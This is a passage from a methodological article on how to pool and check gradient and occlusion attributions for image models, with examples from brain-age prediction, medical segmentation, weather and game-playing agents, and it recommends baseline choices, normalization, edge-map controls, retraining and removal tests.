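Researchers can also confuse a region's effect on the prediction with its effect on the error. *Reframing the Brain Age Prediction Problem* (2023) describes occlusion maps in which red marks regions that make the network overestimate the age and blue marks regions that make it underestimate the age. Suppose a network predicts 65, and covering one region lowers this to 62, so the region adds three years to the prediction. If the person is 60, those years are part of an overestimate, but if the person is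 70, they reduce an underestimate. An explanation of the network should give the region the same value in both cases, because the network and the scan are the same.

Integrated gradients need a baseline, and regression has no natural one. An image classifier usually gives a black picture almost no probability of being a fireboat, so black is a tolerable baseline for that class. But a brain-age network also assigns an age to a black scan. If that age is 45, the regional sums add up to +15 for a brain with a predicted age of 60, −15 for one of 30, and zero for one of 45, although 45 is not a neutral age. Using an average scan of 40-year-olds as the baseline at least gives the sums a clear meaning, because they then explain why the prediction differs from the one for that average scan. For weather, Essafouri and colleagues point out that the states between a baseline and the real atmosphere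 may be physically meaningless.

Even without the $p(1-p)$ factor, a few pictures with large gradients can dominate an average over many. For example, in nine of ten brain scans, the mean absolute gradient might be 1 in the hippocampus and 2 in the cortex, while in the tenth it is 40 and 10. The averages are then 4.9 and 2.8, so the hippocampus ranks first even though the cortex leads in nine scans. Dividing each scan's values by their sum before averaging gives 0.38 for the hippocampus and 0.62 for the cortex. This rescaling hides the network's stronger response to the tenth scan, so both averages are worth reporting.

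### Checks that a careful study reports

Papers should give the pooling rule as a formula and state the scalar score, the attribution method, the treatment of channels and signs, and any scaling between images. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, including the reference values. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Repeating the ranking with a second pooling rule takes little extra work and can change the conclusion, as the ink study shows.

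Reporting the number of pixels in each segment beside its score lets readers see whether the ranking mostly follows size. It is also useful to divide the image in a second way. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) divided body scans into whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ boundaries. Its attributions were Shapley estimates, not gradients. The regular blocks often did best in removal tests, while regions that followed the organs were easier to interpret clinically. A study that uses only an anatomical atlas may therefore give up some faithfulness in exchange for regions with familiar names.

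An edge-map control, like the Sobel edges in the tests of SWAG, pools edge strength over the same segments. If ranking the segments by edge strength gives nearly the same order as ranking them by gradient, the gradient ranking is weak evidence about the network. This control matters for brain scans because the border of a ventricle is a strong edge in every picture. Tan and Deng found that a simple description of edges matched the brain recordings about as well as most of the pretrained models did, so a match with human data needs the same control.

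Retraining shows whether the ranking depends on what the network learned. One retrained copy should differ only in its random seed, to show how much the ranking varies by chance. Another should have no reason to use the suspected feature, like the network trained on balanced ink. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents that learn to play video games. They add up attributions over objects such as a ball or a paddle at different points in training, always on the same images, so any change must come from the weights. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, but repeat their key results with plain gradients and SmoothGrad. They also change the colours of objects in the game Breakout to see whether the agents play worse. Such tests are rare in this field, and they cite an earlier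 finding that researchers had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment.

The last check is to remove the top regions and compare the effect with that of removing random regions of the same size and similar shape. Removal can raise or lower a predicted age or rainfall total, so the study should report the signed change in years or millimetres. The values used to fill a removed region should make sense for the data, and the test should use more than one type of fill where possible. Brioso and colleagues filled removed parts of their CT scans with the value of air. This value has a physical meaning, but a body with an organ-shaped pocket of air is still unlike anything in the training data. Removing the top regions in pairs as well as singly helps find regions that can substitute for each other, a particular risk when predicting age because so much of the brain changes together.
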